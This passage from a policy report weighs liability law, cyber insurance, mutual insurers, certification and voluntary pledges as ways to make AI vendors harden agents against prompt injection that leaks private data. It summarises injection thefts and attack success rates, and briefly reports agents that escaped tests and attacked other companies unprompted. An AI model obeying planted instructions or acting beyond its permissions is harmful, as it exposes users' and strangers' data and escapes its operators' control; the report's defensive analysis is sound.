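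The deadline is hard to set. Grok was still leaking data after eleven weeks, when xAI would still have been within a 90-day limit. xAI would have missed a 30-day limit, but so would Microsoft, which took months to finish fixing EchoLeak. The standard therefore also accepts a temporary shutdown of the feature or a warning. Microsoft could perhaps have blocked images in Copilot's answers while it worked on a full fix.

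All four requirements would likely pass the Hand formula for a large vendor. Outside testers can find weaknesses cheaply, as Gray Swan's public competition showed, and asking users before sending private data to a new address takes them only a few clicks. Requiring a design like Google DeepMind's CaMeL everywhere would probably fail, because CaMeL blocks some useful tasks and makes the others more expensive. But the potential loss (L) is much larger for an agent that reads hospital records, and a court could reasonably expect a design that strict there.

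A company that met the standard could receive immunity from lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the "carrot" approach to making agents safer. A presumption that the company took reasonable care would be safer for the public. The company would normally win, but a victim could still defeat the presumption by showing that the company had ignored a particular weakness. The AI LEAD Act offers companies less protection than either option. A court could consider whether a developer had complied with safety regulations, but could still find the product defective.

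### Forbidding disclaimers

Title II of the AI LEAD Act would restrict the contracts that now protect vendors. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a type of legal procedure, or "unreasonably" limit its liability for harm from the product. The same ban would apply to the terms that consumers accept. Courts would not enforce such clauses, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

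Consumers would gain most, because they could go to court instead of arbitration, join class actions, and ask for more than the small sums that the terms now allow. The shop's position is less certain, because a judge might find it reasonable for two businesses to agree on a cap of one year's fees. Even without a cap, the shop would need a valid claim, and vendors seldom breach contracts in which they promise very little. Title II would therefore accomplish little unless Congress also gave vendors a duty to make their models resistant to prompt injection.

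It may also not apply to indemnities. The shop's promise to cover Anthropic's costs doesn't stop customers from suing Anthropic or reduce what it owes them, but it does require the shop to reimburse Anthropic. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is clearer, because it would void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to others.

Vendors could respond to a voided indemnity by charging deployers more, which in Tsoy's model would leave investment in safety unchanged. Voiding the indemnity would have more effect when the deployer could not have paid it anyway, or was a small customer that signed without understanding the risk.

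European courts may be less willing to accept a warning to users as a defence. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The case did not involve prompt injection, but that defence is even weaker against an injection victim, because an agent may send data away without showing the user anything to check.

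### Losses nobody could prevent, and careless deployers

Vendors can fairly object that no known method stops every injection. Haykel similarly points out that agents can do harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing them. The Hand formula protects a vendor that took all worthwhile precautions, but not one that skipped cheap ones because they were imperfect. Under strict liability, even a careful vendor would pay for the remaining thefts. That isn't necessarily unfair, since the vendor can spread the cost over its customers, but in Tsoy's model strict liability can reduce investment in safety if most losses are unpreventable.

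Deployers might also become careless if vendors paid for everything. But if vendors paid only the victims, deployers would still bear their own losses, such as the shop's $2 million, which would give them a good reason to restrict their agents. Most American states reduce a plaintiff's compensation in proportion to their own fault, so a shop that sued its vendor after giving the agent its whole database would recover less.

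The AI LEAD Act divides liability between developers and deployers badly. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the product. Yet deployers often have the cheapest way to stop a theft, and many of the clearest failures so far were theirs. A better rule would make each company liable for failing to take the precautions it controlled, and let the victim collect the full amount from either if both failed.

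### Developers who cannot pay

Developers who publish their models for anyone to download may have little money, or be in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The threat of a large award does little to deter a company that could never pay it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer also can't make them install a more resistant version.

The AI LEAD Act would let courts hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond their reach. A shop choosing such a developer's model would therefore have a strong reason to check how well the model resists prompt injection. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

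The drawback is that small companies could become afraid to use free models, even well-defended ones, and would pay a large vendor mainly because it could cover a court judgment. Published test results would make this less likely, as would a safe harbour for deployers that chose a model with good results and restricted its permissions. The 2023 strategy's exemption for open-source developers would fit this approach, because it leaves responsibility with the company that sells or runs the finished product.

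### Proving that better training would have helped

A victim who proves that a vendor was careless must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the theft. Test results can help show this. Suppose attacks succeed in 50% of test cases against the vendor's model, as they did against Kimi K3.1 Pro in PromptArmor's benchmark, and a reasonably careful vendor would have reduced that to 10%. Of every 50 attacks that succeeded, 40 would have failed against the better model. If the test resembles the real attack, there is an 80% chance that proper care would have prevented the theft. A civil court requires a probability above 50%.

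A victim of a slightly careless vendor would lose for the same reason. If attacks on that vendor's product succeed 15% of the time, and proper care would have reduced this to 10%, then proper care would have stopped only a third of the successful attacks. Each victim would lose, even though the vendor is responsible for a third of the thefts. American courts have faced this problem in toxic chemical cases, where some require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of illness. Negligence law would therefore mainly pressure the vendors with the weakest defenses. A court could correct this by awarding every victim a third of their loss, but American courts have rarely done so.

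Requiring proof of causation also weakens the earlier result that negligence works if victims recover just over a quarter of their losses. That result assumed a careless vendor would pay for every theft. If courts reliably excluded thefts that would have happened anyway, the vendor could save money by being slightly careless. At a recovery rate of 30%, it would spend $6.7 million, the same as under strict liability.

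The AI LEAD Act would make it somewhat easier to prove a defect. A court could infer one if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. The vendor would argue that a thief's email caused the damage, but the victim would have a good argument that the email was not the sole cause, since it did no damage until the model followed its instructions.

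### Legal costs and slower releases

The shop's 20,000 customers lost an average of $50 each, and hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over that. They would need a class action or a lawsuit by an attorney general, both of which the AI LEAD Act allows. Litigation is also an expensive way to prevent theft. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that legal and administrative costs in product liability cases roughly equal the money that victims receive.

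Even so, liability could be worthwhile. In the worked example, raising the vendor's spending from $2.2 million to $13.1 million cuts the total cost to society by $38.1 million a year. If victims claimed for all of the remaining $14.1 million in losses, and legal costs equalled that amount, society would still be about $24 million better off. With smaller losses or less effective precautions, legal costs could exceed the benefit. A clear safe harbour would limit legal costs by letting both sides predict who would win.

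Liability could also slow the release of useful products. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, several Republicans stressed the need to keep ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Users do lose something when a release is delayed, and the Hand formula includes that loss in B, the burden of precaution. But a vendor can usually release an agent with limited permissions first, such as one that drafts emails, and let it send them later. Since competitors would face the same liability, a cautious company would also lose fewer customers by waiting.

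An unclear standard is more worrying. A vendor that falls just short of reasonable care could become liable for every theft, so if it doesn't know how much care is required, it may spend far too much or withhold a useful product.

### The administration's position and the state of the bills

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration favoured liability over new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also said the government would not give the laboratories a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, likewise argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. He called fears about AI harming people "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

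Their argument depends on existing law making developers pay, but it hardly does so for prompt injection. Legal experts also doubt that current law is strong enough for agents that act without an attacker. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that it remains unsettled whether the company that built the model or the one that used it should pay. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

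None of the federal proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main rule | Would it cover a data leak through injection? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence and strict liability for defects, with limits on disclaimers | Yes, if the leak caused financial, reputational or serious emotional harm | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability even for careful developers | Possibly, depending on how it treats attackers and leaks | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
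| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for inadequate safeguards against hacking by agents | Rarely | Announced around 1 October 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Duty of care to users, plus liability claims | More clearly for users than for strangers | Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 |

PolicyRisk reports that the AI LEAD Act has gained at least two more supporters, Peter Welch and Angus King. But Durbin is retiring, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill, but LaCasse described only plans to do so.

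Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to "users", according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. That word covers an employee whose assistant leaks a mailbox, but not a client whose medical letter was in it. The client might have to rely on the draft's separate negligence and strict liability claims, which Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes.

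*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the bill also displaced ordinary negligence claims under state law, and its federal duty were narrow, some victims of injection could be worse off than they are now. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by overriding state law only where the two conflict and by letting states give people stronger protection.

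## How insurance could price the risk

Most companies now buy cyber insurance, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Deepfakes and Coverage Drift*, so many companies that deploy agents already have an insurer that loses money when their security fails. The insurer can afford tests that a small company can't, and it can base premiums on the results. If agents built on models resistant to prompt injection cost less to insure, deployers have a reason to choose those models and vendors have a reason to build them, even if no court ever holds a vendor liable.

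### From a premium to a safer model

Suppose a theft through the online shop's agent would cost $3 million, and the shop's insurer would cover all of it, including what the shop owed its customers. The insurer tests the agent with two models. It estimates that the yearly chance of a theft is 1% with the weaker model and 0.4% with the more resistant one. Expenses, profit and the cost of holding reserves take up 40% of each premium, so

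premium = (yearly chance of a theft × insured loss) / (1 − 0.4)

All these figures are invented.

| | Weaker model | More resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a theft | 1% | 0.4% |
| Average claims per year, full cover | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Premium, full cover | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Premium if the policy pays at most $500,000 | $8,300 | $3,300 |

With full cover, the shop saves $30,000 a year by using the resistant model, equal to half of what it pays to rent a model. Suppose the weaker model's vendor has 1,000 such customers and could match its competitor's resistance by spending another $10 million a year on training. If it could then raise prices by half of what those customers would save, it would earn an extra $15 million a year, which is more than the training costs.

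The insurer may also find a cheaper precaution. Suppose the shop makes its agent ask for approval before sending private data to a new address, and this halves the chance of a theft with either model. The gap between the premiums falls to $15,000, so the vendor could gain only $7.5 million from the training and would not pay for it. That would be the right decision, because the training would now prevent only $9 million of theft, less than it costs.

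An insurer can also have a better reason to pay for training than any one of its customers does, because a single shop gains little from improving a model that everyone shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with fire. A fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours' houses, and an insurer that covers many of those houses benefits from that protection too. An insurer that covered all 1,000 shops would save $18 million in claims, so it could pay the vendor the $10 million and still gain $8 million. An insurer that covered a third of the shops would save only $6 million and would need other insurers to contribute.

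Low limits on AI claims would remove most of this incentive. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. With that limit, the premiums in the example would differ by $5,000, and the vendor would gain $2.5 million from training that costs $10 million. The shop would bear the remaining $2.5 million of each theft. It might still pay more for the better model, but the premium would reflect little of the benefit, so the shop would have to work out most of it on its own.

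### Few models behind many policies

The vendor in this example buys no insurance, so the risk affects it only through its fees and sales. A shop that has spent months building an agent around one model may not switch to save a few thousand dollars. The premium also excludes losses the shop doesn't have to pay for. If its customers can't win compensation, the insured loss is $2 million and the gap between the premiums shrinks to $20,000.

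A bigger problem for insurers is that many thefts could happen at once. An insurer of 1,000 shops using the weaker model expects ten thefts a year, which would cost it $30 million. If the thefts were independent, $60 million would cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years. But suppose instead that there are no thefts in most years, and once in a century a single new attack works against every shop. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer would owe $3 billion in one year.

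Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Researchers have found a flaw that could leak customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, and have demonstrated injections that spread from one agent to another. None of these shared weaknesses has yet caused a major loss. Vendors patch quickly and sell several models with different weaknesses, and many developers keep another company's model ready as a backup. A backup helps much less against an injection than when a model stops working, because the injected agent seems to be working normally while it leaks data.

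Insurers mostly deal with this risk by keeping limits low and refusing to cover some shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, policies exclude losses from failures of the underlying model. This would make cover for agents easier to provide, but it would weaken vendors' incentive to improve their models, because an insurer that never pays when the model is at fault has little reason to charge less for a better one.

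Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply to an injection, because the model followed the thief's instructions but the deployer gave it too much access. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators rerun the prompts on the bare model to see which part failed. They also note that the planted text may have been on someone else's web page and may since have disappeared.

The model a customer uses can also change during the policy. Kimi K3's successor, for example, did worse than K3 in PromptArmor's tests. If a shop upgraded from K3 to its successor, its risk could rise by more than half while its premium stayed the same until renewal. Insurers could test more often or require customers to report a change of model, but both add to the cost of a small policy.

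### Which policies cover an injection theft

MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers were reviewing their cyber policies in August 2026 because of AI agents, according to the Reuters report *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). Agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from tests and attacked other companies without anyone telling them to. Traditional policies are usually written for security events such as unauthorised access. Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker" and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

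The attacker in an injection theft never logs in, and the agent uses access that the deployer gave it, so the insurer and the customer could disagree about whether anyone broke in. Lowenstein Sandler expects disputes over chatbots that disclose data without a "system intrusion". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) notes that existing cyber cover may apply if the system causes a recognised event, such as a data breach. So the shop would do better with a policy that covers leaks of private data than with one that covers only break-ins.

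| Policy wording | Would it cover the shop's theft? |
|---|---|
| Pays after unauthorised access to a computer system | Open to dispute, because the agent was allowed to open the records |
| Pays when personal data reaches someone who has no right to it | Probably |
| Pays when someone manipulates an AI tool | Yes, up to the limit for AI claims |
| Excludes losses from generative AI | Probably not |
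| Excludes failures of the underlying model | Only if the insurer can't blame the model |

Coalition, a cyber insurer, gives the example of a prompt injection that tricks a hospital chatbot into revealing patients' health information. It calls this a security failure but warns that traditional policies may not fully cover it unless they are clearly worded. Coalition sells cover for AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* likewise tells buyers to check what counts as a "security failure" when AI is one of the causes, because policies differ considerably.

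Reuters found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording, and QBE said that conventional cyber incidents remain covered when AI is involved. Some executives were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. General liability insurers, by contrast, have been able to exclude generative AI since January 2026, using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. Its definition covers any trained system that can create content or responses, which would include an agent that writes emails. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and that regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

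Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. On 10 November 2026, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes adversarial manipulation, unauthorised exposure of data, and actions taken without required approval, so it fits prompt injection well. The policy can pay to investigate and contain an incident and to replace money lost in a manipulated transaction.

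A buyer should still check whether Cowbell's policy would pay if customers sued over a leak. Bacudo's list of covered lawsuits includes discrimination, copyright, bodily injury and property damage, but not privacy, so the shop might need its ordinary cyber policy for those claims. Cowbell's three published examples concern mistaken payments, an agent stuck in a loop, and outdated tax rates, and none involves an attacker.

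Cowbell assesses how well a business can monitor its AI tools, how much authority it gives them and how it governs their use. All three depend on the business. Cowbell considers other information too, but unless the choice of model changes the premium, the policy gives vendors little reason to make their models more resistant to prompt injection.

A deployer's statements in an insurance application can also become grounds for denying a claim, as an insurance lawyer explains in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026). A shop that promised to have a person approve every email might lose its coverage if staff had stopped reading the emails. That risk should encourage honest answers and working safeguards, but if the insurer refuses to pay, the shop may be unable to compensate its customers.

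### How little insurers know about losses

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and they have hardly any for prompt injection. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports that deepfakes and copyright dominate the early record of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, and that businesses that deploy AI barely appear in it. An insurer can learn almost nothing from this record about how often attackers use a planted email to steal a customer list.

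Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Gallagher Re concludes that companies using other firms' AI tools bear most of the risk. Their contracts may make these companies responsible for most losses, even though few people have sued them yet.

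Public records also make it hard to connect a loss with a particular vendor. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents. The tracker relies on voluntary reports, so it misses incidents that nobody notices or that companies keep quiet. Trout and colleagues add that public databases rarely, if ever, give exact costs.

Trout and colleagues also compared the growth of reported AI incidents with that of AI use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The figure covers many unrelated kinds of harm, and they warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the figure is right, an insurer needs to know whether incidents are becoming more expensive.

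Trout and colleagues propose using test results until better claims data exists. Testers would measure how often a system fails and how much damage a determined attacker could do. But these tests don't measure how many attackers will try, so an insurer could badly misjudge the premium even if the tests were perfect. If each serious attempt has a 2% chance of success, a shop that faces one attempt every two years has about a 1% yearly chance of a theft, while a shop that faces 20 attempts a year has a 33% chance.

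An insurer could offer a sensible discount for a more resistant model even before it knows how common attacks are, provided its tests resemble what real attackers do. As long as attempts are rare, halving the chance that each one succeeds roughly halves the risk, whatever the exact number of attempts.

Waiting may not give insurers the data they lack. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an expert who says that insurers learn what their policies should cover as unusual claims come in, and that cyber insurance has existed in substantive form for only about 20 years. By the time injection claims accumulate, many will involve models no longer in use.

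### Whether cyber insurance has improved security

The best evidence that cyber insurers improve security comes from basic safeguards. Insurers came to agree on minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication, and some offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Trout and colleagues argue that competition had kept insurers from requiring these safeguards sooner, because customers could buy cover from a less demanding insurer. They think earlier requirements could have lessened the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

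Trout and colleagues also compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the best quartile had loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers were reducing losses by selecting customers carefully, requiring safeguards and giving advice.

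The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and worst, even if luck explains much of it. An insurer can also achieve a low loss ratio without making anyone's computers safer, by accepting only careful customers, charging more, or refusing more claims.

In a somewhat more informative German survey, cyber losses among insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurance may have helped limit losses, but businesses that buy it may already be more careful, or insurers may have turned away the riskiest applicants.

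Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm. Insurance can even encourage some crimes, such as extortion, because an insured company can afford to pay a larger ransom. This matters less if a thief uses an injection to steal data and sells it elsewhere, though the thief could also demand money from the victim to keep the data private.

Insurance also covers too little of the damage to have a strong effect on its own. It pays for 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and even insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Insurers and their lawyers have sometimes helped customers keep damaging findings from investigations out of court. This saves money on the case but stops other companies from learning how the attack worked.

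A more encouraging example comes from medicine, where American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims, studied what had gone wrong and developed safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts consider the project a major reason. But unlike a patient's death, a file leaked by a company's agent may go unnoticed, so insurers may have fewer claims to learn from.

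Cyber insurance has worked best when insurers could ask for a specific safeguard and check that it was in place. For agents, these safeguards include limits on permissions and on how data can leave. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, reach private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. This is close to Willison's rule for preventing theft, and an insurer could check that an agent follows it without knowing how the model was trained.

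### Making vendors buy insurance

Governments could make model vendors buy their own insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent them. The article argues that AI insurers would similarly demand accurate safety tests, whereas private certifiers hired by developers have no money at stake.

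Drivers are clearly liable for many of the accidents they cause, but model vendors are rarely liable for injection thefts. In the earlier example, injections could cost $200 million a year. If the vendor bore 2% of those losses, its insurer would expect to pay at most $4 million a year and would have little reason to care about the rest. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on liability, because without it vendors have little to insure.

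If liability were stronger, compulsory insurance would help most with small vendors that could not pay a large judgment. It would compensate their victims, and an insurer could refuse to cover a model that failed half its injection tests. Large vendors are a harder case. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that frontier laboratories are so large that they mostly don't need outside insurance, and that they understand their own systems much better than an insurer could. An insurer with less knowledge might misprice the risk or accept the vendor's own tests.

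### An insurer that AI companies own

Frontier developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Members would understand the technology and have a reason to inspect each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that a mutual enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures and certifies agents and employs Trout.

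Nuclear power is the main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute, backed by a mutual insurer, to inspect plants and share information about incidents. Safer operators paid lower premiums, and serious incidents became much rarer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make frontier AI companies share liability, which could lead them to form mutuals and monitor one another, as many large American law firms have done.

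The mutual would need to charge members with weaker models more, using test results that all members accepted. If five members split all claims equally, a member whose weak model caused $10 million of claims would pay only $2 million, and its competitors would pay the other $8 million. The competitors would have a strong reason to demand improvements, but the careless member would have less reason to make them on its own.

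AI companies may also cooperate less readily than nuclear operators. A nuclear accident can turn the public against every plant, while a leak at one AI company may send its customers to another. Vendors with poor results might refuse to join a mutual insurer, although it most needs to influence them.

Trout and colleagues intend the mutual for catastrophes and expect ordinary insurers to cover leaks of customer data. The mutual would therefore not cover a $3 million theft, but it might cover an injection that spread through thousands of companies. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement with three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal support for the largest losses.

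### Certification tied to cover

Insurers can also influence products by asking for a certificate. American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark became an informal condition for insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers encourage towns to adopt and enforce building codes by charging less where enforcement is good.

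AIUC is trying to price the risk of AI agents by combining standards, audits and insurance, a plan described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires agents to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. The international standard ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no scores. AIUC stands to lose money if it certifies and insures a weak agent, but it also earns money by attracting customers who want a certificate.

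AIUC-1 applies to finished agents and has no requirements for the companies that supply their models. It could still influence those companies, because an agent built on a weak model is more likely to fail the tests. But a deployer that has already passed gains nothing from a stronger model unless a better score lowers its premium.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a way to set such prices. An insurer would start from the likely cost and frequency of failures and the amount of AI use, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. A defence such as CaMeL, which enforces separation outside the model, would earn a bigger discount than a filter that a creative attacker might get past. The proposal also includes a shared database of incidents, consistent policy wording and trained investigators. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers cooperate,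 they could offer billions of dollars of cover per company by 2030. Current AI policies have limits of up to $50 million.

They also want vendors to tell insurers which model version a customer uses, whether its filters are on and how often they block something. Premiums could then change when the model changed. But the vendors' evidence would affect the price of using their own products, so insurers would still need independent tests. Customers might also object to that much monitoring.

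### A deposit behind a promise

A company that sells its own agents could promise to pay users itself, without an insurer, when an agent breaks a rule. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The company might promise, for example, that its assistant will email only people on a given list. The company deposits money in advance, and software records what the agent does. If a user reports a violation and an independent verifier confirms it from the records, the system pays the user a fixed sum. The company must also pay if it doesn't produce the records within three days.

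This makes the company that provides the agent pay directly for a violation, even if an injection caused it. It also gives buyers the kind of guarantee Akerlof suggested.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents had to keep clearer records. It also wrongly found violations at a rate of about 7%, which would make the promise more expensive to offer.

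The system pays only registered users, so a stranger whose records leaked would receive nothing. Users also have to notice a problem before they can make a claim, and the rule must be simple enough for software to check. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped the online shop's thief, because a support agent has to answer strangers who write in. The agent's provider would need to promise something else, such as a limit on how many customers' records the agent can open while handling one complaint.

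## What pledges and binding security rules can do

A deposit gives a company something to lose if it breaks its promise. Most public promises about software security have no money behind them, yet the US government has relied more on such promises than on rules to get developers to improve security. The European Union has passed binding rules, though it wrote most of them before people used agents widely.

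### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design pledge, named for the principle that makers should build security into their products rather than leave it to customers. The first 68 signatories included Google, Amazon Web Services and IBM, according to The Fast Mode, and Microsoft also signed. Each promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year. CISA had ordinary business software in mind, but every goal has some counterpart for prompt injection.

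| Subject of the goal | What signatories promised to work towards | A counterpart for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using a second proof of identity to log in | More customers using an approval step before an agent sends private data to a new address |
| Default passwords | Fewer products shipped with a password that anyone can look up | Agents that start with few permissions |
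| Classes of vulnerability | A significant reduction in at least one whole type of flaw | Closing one type of route by which data leaves, or lowering the attack success rate |
| Patches | More customers installing security updates | Moving customers off old versions of an agent |
| Disclosure policy | A channel for researchers' reports, and no legal threats against good-faith testing | A statement that the company accepts reports of injection |
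| CVE records | Prompt and complete records of serious flaws | A record whenever customers need to do something |
| Evidence of intrusions | Better logs for customers | Searchable records of what an agent read and what it then did |

Most of these counterparts would require few resources. The goal on CVE records would have helped users of the three GitHub agents that leaked secret keys, because no company issued a CVE number for the flaws. Google and Microsoft had signed the pledge, but the year it covered for the first signatories had ended by then.

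A pledge to reduce a whole class of vulnerability is hard to keep. Google has reduced memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. These fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because Google had started writing new code in languages that prevent them. No programming language does the same for planted instructions, so a company could not honestly promise to eliminate prompt injection. It could promise to eliminate a narrower class, such as data theft through images that an agent loads from unknown servers.

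For the model itself, a company could promise only a lower attack success rate, and whether it kept that promise could depend on the test used. Suppose OpenAI had promised to cut successful attacks by a factor of ten between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It would have met that target on its own automated test, where the rate fell by a factor of 18, but not on Gray Swan's, where it fell by a factor of about three. The pledge also lets each signatory choose which class of flaw to reduce, so a vendor could meet the goal by removing SQL injection from its billing software without changing its agents.

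### What signatories reported and who checked

After six months, companies said they had made significant security improvements, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*. Amazon reported that more than 750,000 of the most powerful accounts on its cloud service had turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. But Amazon had announced in 2023, before the pledge existed, that it would start requiring this, so its progress report doesn't show that the pledge caused the improvement.

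CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts, which CISA didn't audit, with a disclaimer that the agency endorses none of the companies or products. Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, told The Record that the pledge had got companies to make incremental improvements faster than before. The agency tracked signatories' progress internally but would not remove those that fell behind. A buyer therefore can't tell from the list whether a company met all seven goals or did nothing after signing.

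The officials who led the programme left CISA in 2025. The pledge still exists, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (Bright Defense, 2026) reports that the agency listed 367 signatories by mid-2026. Bright Defense recommends that buyers use the list as a starting point for questions to their suppliers, and the list can support little more than that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, was not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

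1. Internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

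The accord does not mention prompt injection. The companies promise to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to test agents that had broken into other organisations' systems with no attacker directing them. The phrase might cover an agent that enters a stranger's server because of a planted instruction. It doesn't fit the more common theft well, in which an assistant emails out a file, because the assistant usually had permission to open that file.

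The accord provides for an outside auditor, which CISA's pledge never required. But the auditor has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the intended result is. If a vendor designed its safeguards to stop 90% of injections and they do, the auditor could approve them even though a competitor's stop 99%. The accord also sets no target for any kind of failure, and the auditor reports to the board, so customers may never see the findings.

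Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though according to its text, laws might follow. It became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when the companies and the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, set deadlines for four of its main goals. They are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

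The companies also agreed to meet regularly and write shared standards. If those standards included a common test for prompt injection, with published results, the test could help buyers more than anything now in the accord.

### When a promise changes behaviour

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. A careless company can sign a pledge of this kind as easily as a careful one, so buyers can't use the pledge to tell which companies are careful.

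In the worked example, the vendor that bore 5% of injection losses would be $8.5 million a year worse off if it raised its spending to the best level for society. It will keep a pledge to do so only if breaking the pledge would cost it more than that in lost customers or penalties. If outsiders have a one in five chance of noticing a broken pledge, the resulting losses must be about $43 million when they do.

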